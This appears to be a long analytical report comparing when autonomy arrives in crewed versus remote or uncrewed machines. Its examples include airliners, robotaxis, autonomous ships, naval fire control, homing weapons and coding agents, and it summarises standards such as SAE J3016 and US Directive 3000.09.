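# Does autonomy arrive first beside a present human or in remote uncrewed systems?

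## What counts as autonomy, and what counts as a person being present?

Automation means a machine carrying out all or part of a task that a person used to do. As it has spread through naval gunnery, aviation, driving and, most recently, programming, some of the people who did the work have stayed beside the machine, others have moved to a distant screen, and some have left altogether. The historian David Mindell disputes the common expectation that machines begin with a crew, go on to remote control and end up working alone. Checking that sequence against the record first requires defining "autonomous" and "present", two words that people use loosely.

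An airliner can land itself in fog while two pilots watch from their seats. A robotaxi can cross a city with nobody in the driver's seat, calling a help desk, perhaps hundreds of miles away, when it gets stuck. The robotaxi is probably more autonomous. Most people would think so because of the empty seat, but that is a poor reason, since a person could be steering an identical car over a radio link, and that car would have practically no autonomy.

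### How much the machine does, and where the person is

Autonomy is how much of the task the machine does, from a little to all of it. Human presence is a separate scale, based on where the nearest person who could do the task is: at the controls, aboard as a passenger, at a remote console, or nowhere.

Official definitions have treated the absence of a person on board as part of autonomy. In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, defined an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) called this definition unfortunate, because hardly anyone would design an aircraft to shut its operators out, and a suitably equipped aircraft could fly autonomously with a crew and passengers on board. The report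 preferred to say that the aircraft "does not require" a pilot's intervention. With that wording, and without the word "unmanned", the definition no longer depends on where the person is.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, avoids the word "unmanned" because people apply it both to a car with a remote driver and to a car that drives itself. It also avoids "autonomous", partly because the word hides whether the vehicle depends on anyone outside it. *J3016* would call a car that depends on outside parties for important functions "cooperative", which might well cover the robotaxi and its help desk.

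The two scales vary independently, and every combination of them exists.

| Nearest capable person | Machine does little, or only part, of the task | Machine does the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| At the controls | A car holding its lane and speed under a watching driver | An airliner landing itself with two pilots in their seats |
| Aboard, away from the controls | A ship steered from shore with seafarers on board | A robotaxi with a licensed driver riding in the back |
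| At a remote console | A radio-controlled aircraft of the 1930s, flown by a pilot on the ground | The same robotaxi, empty, with a help desk to call |
| Nowhere in reach | The Kettering Bug, a pilotless aircraft of 1918 that an autopilot held level | A coding agent working overnight with nobody watching |

The robotaxi changes rows when its passenger gets out, though nothing about the machine has changed.

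On the vertical scale, time matters more than distance. A present human is a person in the same vehicle, ship or working session who can take over within seconds. A passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi is aboard but not present in this sense. A remote supervisor watches, advises or controls from elsewhere over a communications link. The supervisor's usefulness depends on the link delay, which is the time between an event at the machine and the effect of the response, and on the supervision ratio, which is the number of machines one person oversees at a time. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board.

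An example from SAE International's standard shows why takeover time, in seconds, is the better measure of presence. Some cars park themselves while the owner holds down a button on the key fob, letting go if a dog runs in front of the car. The standard classes this owner as a "remote driver", even when the owner is sitting in the back seat. Judged by takeover time, the owner is present whether outside the car or in the back seat.

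The horizontal scale should distinguish autonomy from automation in general. Autonomy means a machine choosing and carrying out its own actions towards a set goal, without a person directing each step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, treats autonomy as a subset of automation, distinguished by active decision-making. Engineers of a classical automatic system, such as a welding robot, shape its surroundings along with the machine so that few surprises can arise. An autonomous robot has to cope with less predictable surroundings. Much of the case for the robotaxi rests on this difference. An airliner landing itself typically follows radio beams to a runway that other people have kept clear, while a robotaxi on a city street has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans.

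### One function or a whole mission

Landing, steering and firing are functions. A mission, such as carrying two hundred people from one city to another, combines many functions with decisions about when to perform each one. A machine can perform a function entirely by itself during a mission that people run from start to finish, as an airliner does when it lands itself.

The National Research Council describes autonomy using a loop from air combat: observe, orient, decide, act. A flight control system may repeat this loop thirty times a second just to keep the aircraft steady. The same loop also describes changing heading or conducting a complete mission. Saying that an aircraft "decides for itself" therefore tells readers very little unless we also specify what it decides.

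The National Research Council places antilock brakes at the far end of the range, as fully automatic, because they act without anyone's approval. SAE International places a car whose only automation is antilock brakes at Level 0, no driving automation, because a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's job. Both classifications are correct because the first concerns the function of releasing a locked wheel and the second concerns the task of driving.

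Many cases fall between automating a single function and automating a whole mission. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a version of the driving standard published jointly by SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization, separates features that perform one manoeuvre, features that cover part of a trip and features that cover all of it. One intermediate case is a car that finds a space in a designated car park with nobody aboard while its owner shops. It is driverless while it parks, but the owner then drives it home like any other car.

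Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated aircraft, thinks that rating a whole machine's autonomy with one number does practical harm. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (2018), she said that engineering students who hear of a "level five" set out to design to it. A single mission has several levels at once, which vary by function and even by phase of flight.

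### The published scales

The best-known general scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It ranks ten levels by who chooses the action and what the human is told about it. At level 1 the human does everything up to handing the job over for execution. Over levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then recommends one, then selects an action that the human may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its program determines that the human should know at level 9. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

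Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation don't specify where the human is. They were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, whose operators were always elsewhere, so they had little need to include location. Engineers have since applied the scale to cockpits and control rooms, where location matters. At level 6, for example, the human's veto must arrive in time. Three seconds' warning may be enough for a pilot with a hand near the switch, but it is too short for an operator whose link takes four seconds.

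SAE International's levels for driving turn on a division of labour:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the system handles both, and the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions, and a person must respond when it asks for help or when the car plainly breaks down.
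- Level 4: the system also provides its own fallback under those conditions, normally by bringing the car to a safe stop.
- Level 5: the same, wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive.

The fallback is the person or system expected to take over when the automation fails. A system may drive well and still be unable to handle its own failures. A system can also reach a high level of automation on an easy task. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, since hardly anything can get in their way.

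Here too, the level does not specify where the person is. SAE International has separate terms for that. At Levels 0 to 2 the driver may be in the car or remote. At Level 3 the person standing by may be in the driver's seat or at a distant console. The 2021 revision extended the remote option to vehicles designed to run without a driver. At Levels 4 and 5 anyone inside is a passenger, and anyone outside is a dispatcher or a "remote assistant". Help desk staff are remote assistants. If the car stops for an object in its lane, an assistant may look through the cameras, recognise an empty bag and tell the car to proceed, but the car does the driving. Somebody who steers or brakes from afar is a remote driver, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

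Shipping has a scale that does include the person's position, but it combines position and autonomy in one ranking, so a higher degree doesn't always mean more autonomy. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, distinguished four degrees. At degree one, seafarers are on board with automated support, and IMO's *Autonomous shipping* allows some operations to run unsupervised as long as the crew are ready to take control. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, degree two is remote control with seafarers still aboard, degree three is remote control with none aboard, and at degree four the ship's own systems determine its actions. Moving from degree one to degree three removes the crew without requiring the ship to do anything more on its own. A degree-three ship steered by hand from shore may be less autonomous than a degree-one ship that holds its course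 for hours untended.

The IMO's new safety code for such ships, which took effect on a voluntary basis in July 2026, separates autonomy from human presence more fully. Friedman (2026) points out in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code covers remotely operated and autonomous ships even when they carry a crew. It applies to individual functions as well as to whole ships, according to DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*. The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), so the code settles who answers for an accident without requiring that person to be aboard.

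### Three dates for each case

A claim about where autonomy "came first" needs more than one date, because a machine takes over a function in three steps. In step 1, automatic function, a machine performs the whole function without human action for the first time. In step 2, routine automatic use, the machine performs it in ordinary service while a person can still take over. In step 3, fallback withdrawn, ordinary service continues with no person in a position to take over in time.

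For the landing of large aircraft, step 1 had happened by 1947, when, according to the National Research Council, a transport aircraft crossed the Atlantic entirely under autopilot, including take-off and landing. Step 2 followed in the 1960s, when airlines began landing passengers automatically on scheduled flights. Step 3 has not happened, because airliners still have two pilots in the cockpit. Whether airliners became autonomous very early or have yet to do so therefore depends on which step counts as autonomy.

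Comparing the airliner with an uncrewed aircraft can even reverse the order. The first ground station for the Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, had no stick or rudder pedals when it appeared in 1998. Delays over long-distance links ruled out flying such aircraft by hand from the ground, and automatic take-off and landing made it unnecessary. The airliner is decades ahead of the Global Hawk on steps 1 and 2, but the drone is arguably ahead of every airliner on step 3, depending on whether an operator who can send commands but cannot fly the aircraft counts as a fallback.

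These steps describe what happens in practice, whereas SAE International's levels describe the role a designer intends. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is still the driver, and a Level 4 car is still Level 4 with a test driver behind the wheel. A robotaxi service takes step 3 on the day it begins carrying the public with nobody placed to take over in time, regardless of what its engineers originally designed. For each case that follows, from naval guns to coding agents, the report names a function and dates each of the three steps, or states that the step has not yet happened.

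### Presence when no body is at risk

A pilot in a cockpit can see what the aircraft is doing, can act on it at once, and will be in the crash if there is one. These features of being present don't all carry over to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software, because the developer can follow its work but won't be physically hurt by even its worst bug. Distance also matters much less, since a developer can follow an agent on a rented computer in another country almost as easily as one on the desk.

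A person counts as present if they watch the agent work and can stop it. In an attended session, the user does this and can also approve the agent's actions. An unattended agent works alone, usually on a cloud machine, and returns finished work for review. The reviewer, however careful and skilled, sees the work only after the agent has acted. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that asks before each command is at level 5, and one that goes ahead while its user can stop it is at level 6.

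A developer who starts a session and then turns to e-mail is hard to classify. SAE International distinguishes monitoring a system from being receptive to its alerts, since a person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. The developer reading e-mail will notice if the agent stops to ask a question, but will probably miss a wrong command that runs without an error. Someone who is free to watch may also stop doing so because the agent has usually been right, which is known as automation complacency. Such a user still counts as present, just as an inattentive driver is still the driver, because they can take over within seconds. Whether that is fast enough depends on the command. A user can interrupt a long test run halfway through without harm, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user can see that it ran.

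## Why would autonomy come first in one place or the other?

In the most familiar account of how machines become autonomous, people first work them by hand, then from a distance, and finally leave them to work alone. The order makes some engineering sense. A remotely controlled vehicle needs cameras, sensors and controls that respond to electronic commands, and once a person can send those commands over a cable or radio link, a computer can too. Mindell recalled in a 2015 talk at Google that when he was a young engineer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the late 1980s, he and everyone else there thought seafloor exploration was moving from crewed vehicles to remote ones and then to autonomous ones.

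A regulator can number levels of autonomy from simple to difficult without predicting the order in which they will arrive, so official classifications that match this linear account don't confirm it. The IMO's four degrees for ships run in roughly this order. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued its guidance on artificial intelligence in a similar order, first for systems that assist people, then for systems that cooperate with them, and only then for a third level. The committee behind the driving levels wrote in 2014 that they "imply no particular order of market introduction", a passage that the International Transport Forum's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015) reproduces.

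Mindell cites the political scientist Peter Singer as the typical believer in linear progress. Singer wrote in *Wired for War* that policymakers and the technology itself were "moving rapidly toward pushing humans out of the loop". That sentence predicts that humans will be removed but doesn't mention a remote stage, so someone could accept the prediction and still doubt that a remote stage comes first.

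### Mindell's three myths

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), Mindell rejects the sequence as the "myth of linear progress", along with two other myths. The "myth of replacement" is the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. He argues that automation rarely just mechanises a task, and more often makes it more complex, adds to the workload or moves the work to somebody else. The "myth of full autonomy" is the idea that robots can or should operate entirely on their own. Mindell argues that automation changes what people do around a machine but never removes them.

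In the deep sea, aviation, war and space, Mindell finds that engineers plan for full autonomy in the laboratory, and people put human controls back in when the machine goes into use. The designers of the Apollo computer imagined two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. Mindell told Robohub in *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017) that the Predator drone began as a plan for a fully autonomous aircraft and ended up needing hundreds of people. He prefers to aim for a "perfect five", halfway up a ten-level scale derived from Sheridan's, where a person can turn parts of the automation on and off as needed.

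One argument for the pattern is that engineers can't foresee everything a machine will meet. IEEE Spectrum reports Mindell as saying that to send out a machine with no human input, they must completely understand the task and its surroundings beforehand, and that people on the spot always see things nobody foresaw. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias objected that a driverless car doesn't have to be perfect, only better than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on roads in the United States. One commenter quoted an interview in which Mindell replied that researchers know a great deal about crashes but much less about ordinary driving, in which people cope with a fallen stop sign or a dead traffic light and nobody records it. The International Transport Forum similarly argued that since most driving involves no crash, the real test is whether the machine can match what drivers do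 the rest of the time. This is a fair reason to measure driverless cars carefully, but it doesn't prove that they will do badly.

Some of Mindell's position is too broad to test. Mindell says one can find a "wrapper of human control" around any apparently autonomous system, and includes in it the programmers and whoever sent the machine out, so no machine could be a counterexample. But anyone can check whether a machine has reached step 3, the withdrawal of the fallback, and Mindell made a forecast about cars that bears on it.

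In October 2015 Mindell told IEEE Spectrum to expect "fully autonomous vehicles in niche applications", such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and senior citizen centres, which he described as "places with well-controlled conditions and environments that are not changing much". Everywhere else, he said, "we still want people there to mitigate the risks to human life". MIT News' *Robots and us* adds the forecast that, for technical and social reasons, the fully driverless model would not be the most successful. It also quotes the book, which calls Google's approach "a more brittle, less functional solution" than automation built around people.

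None of these statements has a deadline. The forecast about places is wrong if driverless cars carry the public through ordinary, changing city streets, and Electrek (2025) was already reporting hundreds of thousands of paid Waymo rides a week in three states. The comparative forecast is harder to judge because "successful" could refer to sales, miles or safety. One commenter on Overcoming Bias offered Mindell a more clearly defined bet, at two-to-one odds for up to $100, that a Level 4 car would be in mass production, at more than 10,000 a year, before 2030.

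Mindell could also be right about one myth and wrong about another. A driverless car that never went through a period of routine remote control would support his claim that linear progress is a myth, but count against his claim that full autonomy is one.

### Automation that grows up beside a person

Another expectation is that automation will mature in machines that still have a driver, pilot or user, and that the person will gradually become unnecessary. Raj Rajkumar, who co-directed research on autonomous driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told the podcast 99% Invisible that cars would handle more and more situations until "one fine day the vehicle is able to control itself completely". He said the last step would be so small that people would barely notice it, and he expected the process to take 10 to 20 years.

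Andrej Karpathy gives similar advice to people building AI products in his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He worked for five years at Tesla, where the driver assistance took on more tasks over time, and he recommends an "autonomy slider" that lets users of coding tools choose how much the AI does, from completing a line to changing a whole project. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes companies bringing in AI agents through "graduated trust", in which the agent at first only proposes actions, then acts with human approval at important points, and later acts alone within set permissions.

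Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, thought the conventional wisdom was that driver assistance would improve until cars drove themselves, and he thought it was wrong. In a 2015 TED talk (transcribed on Digitalcast), he compared this approach to practising jumping in the hope of learning to fly. He told 99% Invisible that a steering wheel implies somebody will use it, and that taking the driver out removes "a part of the system that you can't design". Mindell agrees that the handover between car and driver is difficult. In a review of Mindell's book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Hathaway writes that Mindell thinks Google avoided this hard but probably solvable problem by taking on ones it might never solve.

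In 2015, the International Transport Forum saw two strategies in the industry. Traditional carmakers were following "something everywhere", adding automation to ordinary cars that still had drivers. Newcomers preferred "everything somewhere", running vehicles without a driver in a few easy places and then adding more.

Rajkumar was talking about cars and Karpathy mostly about software. Neither went as far as the general claim that autonomy appears first beside a present human because that person makes an immature machine tolerable to use. That claim remains a hypothesis. If it is right, steps 1 and 2 should come earlier on crewed machines than on uncrewed ones doing the same job, and step 3 should come later, in machines descended from the crewed ones. In the linear account, a period of routine remote control must come before step 3. If Mindell is right, step 3 should be rare outside controlled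 surroundings, however early step 1 came.

### What favours a present human

A machine that fails often is easier to put into service if somebody nearby can take over. How much that person helps depends on whether the machine can stop when something goes wrong. A car usually can, though the International Transport Forum notes that stopping safely is easier in a car park than on an urban expressway. An airliner can't stop in mid-flight, which one commenter on Overcoming Bias gave as the reason for keeping pilots aboard.

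Long tasks make the problem worse. *From Determinism to Delegation* calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right, and independent errors, has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 dependent steps. If a person checks and corrects the work after every fifth step, the agent needs to get only five steps in a row right, which it does about 77% of the time.

The corrections also help the designers. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a piece of set-up was missing, although the code it had inspected contained it. A developer at the keyboard could have fixed the location at once and been more suspicious of the later report. Designers can find such errors in an unattended agent's logs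 too, but the logs won't include a competent person's correction unless somebody adds one later.

The law also gives companies a reason to start with a human present, because a driver or a ship's master can be held responsible. gCaptain reported that the IMO's review of shipping treaties left open what remote operators would be responsible for and who would be liable for an autonomous system's decisions. The International Transport Forum expected liability for cars to shift gradually from drivers to manufacturers, and considered this an important barrier for manufacturers. California at the time allowed autonomous cars on its roads only if a human could drive them. Google therefore added a removable steering wheel and pedals to prototypes it had designed without them, 99% Invisible reported. Mindell says that airliner controls partly serve to shift liability. A manufacturer may likewise want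 a person in the seat to take the blame, even one who can do little to help.

Some functions become automatic on crewed machines because they are too fast for the crew. The International Transport Forum lists antilock brakes, stability control and emergency braking as systems that act beyond human capability. The people aboard can't serve as a fallback for these systems, but protecting them is the reason for having the systems, and that reason doesn't apply to an empty car.

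### What favours an uncrewed machine

When nobody is aboard, a crash destroys only the machine and whatever it hits. Mindell worked on an autonomous helicopter for the US Navy's research office that would deliver supplies without risking a pilot. The team asked Marines with experience in Iraq and Afghanistan how they would like to receive cargo this way. The Marines were horrified by the thought of a ten-ton aircraft coming at them at 100 knots with nobody in it. The engineers eventually gave the person on the ground a few simple commands, such as sending the helicopter away or choosing another landing place. So the advantage of an empty machine is largest over empty ground or sea. Mindell estimated that engineers had solved take-off, flight and landing without a pilot 20 years earlier, but had barely begun to do the same between busy airports.

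Leaving out the human operator saves space as well as wages, so a delivery robot can be small enough to use a footpath. A car that needs no driver can also carry people who can't drive. In the Digitalcast transcript, Urmson describes a blind man whose half-hour journey to work takes two hours by public transport. The savings vary a good deal between industries. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that removing the pilot from an airliner would hardly change the cost of the flight, so airlines have little reason to try.

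The last cause is the quality of the communications link. Where the link is slow, jammed or absent, a machine with nobody aboard must act for itself or do nothing. Mindell told MIT News that better communications made fully autonomous submersibles less useful, because the vehicles worked better with even a little human direction. This is a problem for the linear account, in which remote control prepares the way for autonomy, because a remote supervisor with a reliable connection may remove the reason for developing autonomy at all.

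### An illustrative calculation

A small cost model shows how these causes trade off against one another. The numbers are invented.

Hourly cost = failures per hour × share not caught × harm per failure + wage ÷ machines per person

Suppose that an uncaught failure does $10,000 of harm and that people earn $40 an hour. A remote supervisor oversees 20 machines, at $2 an hour per machine, and catches 30% of failures. A present human oversees one machine and catches 90% of failures while they are frequent, but only 50% once they are rare. People tend to catch a smaller share of failures as machines improve, partly because, as *The Institutional Window* (2026) points out, they have fewer failures to learn from. When failures are frequent, at one every 100 hours, a present human costs an average of $10 an hour in missed failures plus $40 an hour in wages.

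| Failures per hour | Present human | Remote supervisor of 20 machines | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $50 | $72 | $100 |
| 0.001 | $45 | $9 | $10 |
| 0.0001 | $40.50 | $2.70 | $1 |

As the machine improves, the cheapest arrangement changes from a present human to a remote supervisor and then to nobody. This is the linear account's sequence, and an owner who could choose freely among the three arrangements and considered only cost might well follow it, so the account is less naive than Mindell makes it sound. Wages matter more than inattention here. At the middle failure rate, a present human who still caught 90% of failures would cost $41, compared with $9 for the supervisor. Inattention could change the order at the worst failure rate, where a present human who caught only half the failures would cost $90 and the supervisor would already be cheaper.

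The result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. If each failure did $10 million of harm, a present human would be the cheapest choice even at the lowest failure rate, at $540 an hour against $702 for the supervisor and $1,000 for using nobody. This resembles Mindell's expectation, and probably the case of the airliner. If instead half of the original $10,000 was injury to the person aboard, a failure of an empty machine does only $5,000 of harm. At the highest failure rate, the supervisor then costs $37 an hour, while using nobody costs $50, the same as a present human.

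Published models include factors that this one omits. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* counts false alarms as well as misses, since a person who takes over needlessly can cause an accident. In *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), an AI agent passes only some decisions to a person, and the owner's total cost is the human attention paid for in those cases plus a penalty for errors in the rest. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* treats how much to check and how often to hand control back and forth as choices to make over time. The table also puts no value on learning. A company that pays $45 for a present human when a remote supervisor would cost $9 may get corrections that reduce the failure rate sooner, which is perhaps the best economic argument for expecting autonomy to mature beside a person.

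The order changes again if a person can't be aboard because the machine is too small or the place too dangerous. Remote supervision is then the cheapest choice from the start, at $72 against $100, and stays cheapest until failures fall below about one in 1,500 hours.

If the link fails completely, the supervisor catches nothing and still costs $2, so leaving the machine alone is cheaper at every failure rate. A link that works some of the time may be worth paying for, but at the middle failure rate it has to work at least two-thirds of the time. Without a link, an owner who can put a person aboard would go from a present human at $50 to nobody at $10, with no remote stage in between.

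If an owner can't use a person aboard or a link, they have to send the machine out alone at $100 an hour or not send it. If the job is worth more than $100 an hour, the machine will work without a fallback from its first day in service, when it is least reliable.

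## Did automatic weapons fire begin on crewed ships or in uncrewed weapons?

Whether automatic weapons fire began on crewed ships or in uncrewed weapons depends on how much of a gunner's job a weapon must do to count as automatic. Early torpedoes carried no crew and had no link to the ship that launched them, so from the start no one could take over if they failed. Warships' deck guns had crews, and machines took over the gunners' work gradually. Both eventually led to weapons that attack without human approval.

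### From detecting a target to hitting it

Engaging a target takes seven steps: detect it, track its movement, predict where it will be when the shot arrives, aim, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the damage. Most of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns the decision whether to attack, while the other six steps are about how to hit the target.

The main American policy on such weapons also classifies them by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself in, as long as an operator has selected what it attacks. A machine can therefore do six of the seven steps and still be semi-autonomous.

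An operator can select a particular group of targets, such as a flotilla, but choosing a type of ship does not count as selecting here. An officer who sends a weapon after three destroyers on the horizon has selected the targets, while one who sends it after any destroyer it can find has left the selection to the weapon.

A weapon can also be autonomous under the directive even if a person is watching it and can stop it. The department calls such weapons "operator-supervised". By this definition, a gun that fires by itself is equally autonomous whether it is on an uncrewed boat or beside a sailor ready to switch it off.

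### How ships automated the steps

Between about 1910 and 1920, warships acquired mechanical computers, including the British Dreyer Table and the American Ford Rangekeeper, to predict where a target would be when a shell landed. Gunners needed these predictions because a shell fired at a distant ship spends many seconds in the air while the ship keeps moving. (Mindell's earlier book, *Between Human and Machine*, discusses naval fire control.)

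Suppose an enemy ship is 12,000 metres away, coming closer at 10 metres a second and moving sideways at 12 metres a second, and that a shell averages 500 metres a second. The shell takes 24 seconds to cover the present distance, during which the ship moves 240 metres closer and 288 metres sideways. The ship is then 11,764 metres away, so a shell aimed at that point would arrive about half a second early. Repeating the calculation with the new distance gives a flight time of 23.5 seconds, during which the ship moves 235 metres closer and 282 metres sideways. Another repetition changes the answer by less than a metre. The gun has to point about 1.4 degrees to one side of where the ship is now.

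This simple version leaves out the wind and the firing ship's own movement. All the numbers also change from moment to moment, so a machine that recalculates continuously is very useful. But the machine only projects the target's present movement forward. If its estimate of the target's sideways speed is wrong by one metre a second, the shell lands about 24 metres off. If the enemy ship turns after the gun fires, the shell misses even though the calculation was right.

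A rangekeeper automated one of the seven steps. By 1944, radar-directed guns had linked three of them. Radar tracked the target and sent data to a computer, which predicted the target's position and aimed the gun, but people still chose what to shoot at.

Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that entered service on American warships in about 1980, can carry out the whole firing sequence on its own once the crew have switched it to automatic. It fires at missiles in the last moments of their approach, when their paths are easier to predict in one respect, because they have very little time to turn before the bullets arrive. A bullet travelling at 1,000 metres a second and a missile approaching at 300 close a gap of 1,500 metres in just over a second.

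Aegis, the American system that coordinates a warship's radar and missiles, has several modes, as does Patriot, a missile system that defends places on land. The crew can decide each shot themselves or let the system fire unless they stop it. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, that is roughly the difference between level 5 and level 6. The same ship can switch between these levels, so whether Aegis is autonomous depends on the mode. For the purposes of review, the Department of Defense classifies a weapon by its most autonomous mode, so a weapon counts as purely semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously.

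### Weapons that nobody could call back

The Whitehead torpedo of 1866 drove itself through the water on a preset course but did none of the seven steps. The crew had to detect, predict, aim and decide before launch, and no one could correct a mistake afterwards.

The slower the weapon, the further such mistakes put it off target. A torpedo travelling at 20 metres a second needs about 55 seconds to hit a ship that starts 1,000 metres away and crosses its path at 8 metres a second. The ship covers 436 metres in that time. If the crew firing the torpedo misjudge the ship's speed by one metre a second, their aim will be off by 55 metres, enough to miss a 100-metre ship when aiming at its middle.

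Homing torpedoes, which came into use in 1943, mostly removed this problem. A homing torpedo steers towards the sound of a ship and corrects its aim during the run, so a ship that turns does not necessarily escape. This made the rangekeeper's prediction before firing much less important, but the torpedo had to do some of the detecting and tracking itself after launch, when nobody could control it.

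Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It searches for radar transmissions and dives on their source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but they don't need to know whether any particular radar is there.

| Weapon | What the machine does | Can a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyer Table, Ford Rangekeeper | Predicts | Yes, at every other step |
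| Radar-directed gun, 1944 | Tracks, predicts and aims | Yes, until the shot |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | All seven steps | Yes, by stopping it |
| Whitehead torpedo, V-1 flying bomb | Keeps to a course set before launch | No |
| Homing torpedo | Detects, tracks and steers after launch | No |
| Harpy | Searches, selects a target of a given kind and attacks it | No |

### Is a homing weapon autonomous?

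Autonomy requires a system to choose its actions, as well as to act without anyone being able to intervene. The Whitehead torpedo met only the second condition, as a thrown stone does. It held a fixed course whether or not a target was there, so it made no choice that depended on its target.

Homing weapons are harder to classify. A homing torpedo has some autonomy in reaching a ship, because it steers by the sound it detects and nobody directs each turn. Whether it also selects the ship depends on how people use it. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" homing weapons as semi-autonomous when their users follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets an operator has selected. By that test, a homing torpedo fired at a lone ship is semi-autonomous, but one fired towards a convoy, to hit whichever ship it detects best, does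 at least part of the selecting.

Identical hardware can fall on either side of the line, depending on how a person uses it. Someone who picks the time and place of launch so that only one ship is within range has effectively selected that ship, which isn't true if several ships are within range. The same reasoning applies to drones that a pilot steers to a target and that then home in by themselves. Harpy is a clearer case. It is autonomous under the directive's definition because "any radar in this area" is a type of target rather than a particular group.

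Mines are a difficult case for this definition because a mine waits for weeks and attacks whatever sets it off, with no operator involved, which seems much like selecting and engaging a target. The directive excludes mines, along with unguided munitions and those that an operator steers by hand. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The exclusion of mines suggests that even a carefully written definition needs a list of exceptions to give the results its drafters want.

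### The guns against the V-1

In 1944 weapons from the two lines of development were used against each other over England. Germany launched V-1 flying bombs at London, and the defenders tried to shoot them down with radar-directed guns. The V-1 had no pilot; an autopilot held it on course, and nobody could redirect it after launch.

The V-1 had no pilot and couldn't detect or respond to the guns, which made it an unusually good target for a machine that predicts where a target will be. Suppose a shell takes ten seconds to reach a flying bomb moving at 150 metres a second. The gun has to aim 1,500 metres ahead, which works well if the bomb flies straight. A bomber's pilot could turn in those ten seconds, and even a gentle turn, with a sideways acceleration of half that of gravity, would put the bomber about 250 metres from the predicted point.

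The V-1 had passed step 3, the withdrawal of the fallback, while the guns still had crews. But the guns' machinery had the harder task. It had to follow a small, fast object and place a shell near it, whereas the V-1 only had to come down somewhere in a very large city. A weapon needs little autonomy to operate without people if its users accept that much inaccuracy. The V-1's task was easy because its users did not care whom it killed, unlike the task of airport shuttles, which is easy because they run on enclosed tracks.

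### Why ships could fire without asking

Three features of a missile attack on a ship make automatic fire easier to accept than elsewhere. The most obvious is the lack of time. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar first detects it 6,000 metres away, the crew have 20 seconds to respond. If four missiles arrive together and an operator takes five seconds to check and approve each shot, the fourth approval comes just as the missiles hit. Approval causes no such delay if the weapon fires automatically and the operator only steps in to stop wrong shots.

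The target is also a machine. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and few harmless objects fly very fast and low towards a warship. Even so, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* and Patriot batteries have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them.

Finally, if the gun fires too late, the crew may die, including the operator who was waiting to be sure. In most other uses of force, a machine is safer if it does nothing when in doubt. On a crewed ship, unlike an empty one, designers have to weigh the risk of killing people by firing in error against the risk of letting the crew die by holding fire.

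Automatic fire still depends on human judgement, but the crew exercises it earlier, when somebody decides that the ship is in danger, that the surrounding air is clear enough and that the system may fire. After that, the sailor beside Phalanx is only a weak fallback, who can stop the gun within seconds but can't shoot down a missile by hand if the gun fails.

### What the American directive exempts

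Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Paul Scharre, who later wrote *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons, led the group that drafted it, according to the think tank CNAS (2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires a senior review for most autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

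Ship defence is largely exempt from this review, on conditions that closely match the reasons for allowing it. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. It must be used for local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or numerous enough to saturate the defences, and it must protect an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it.

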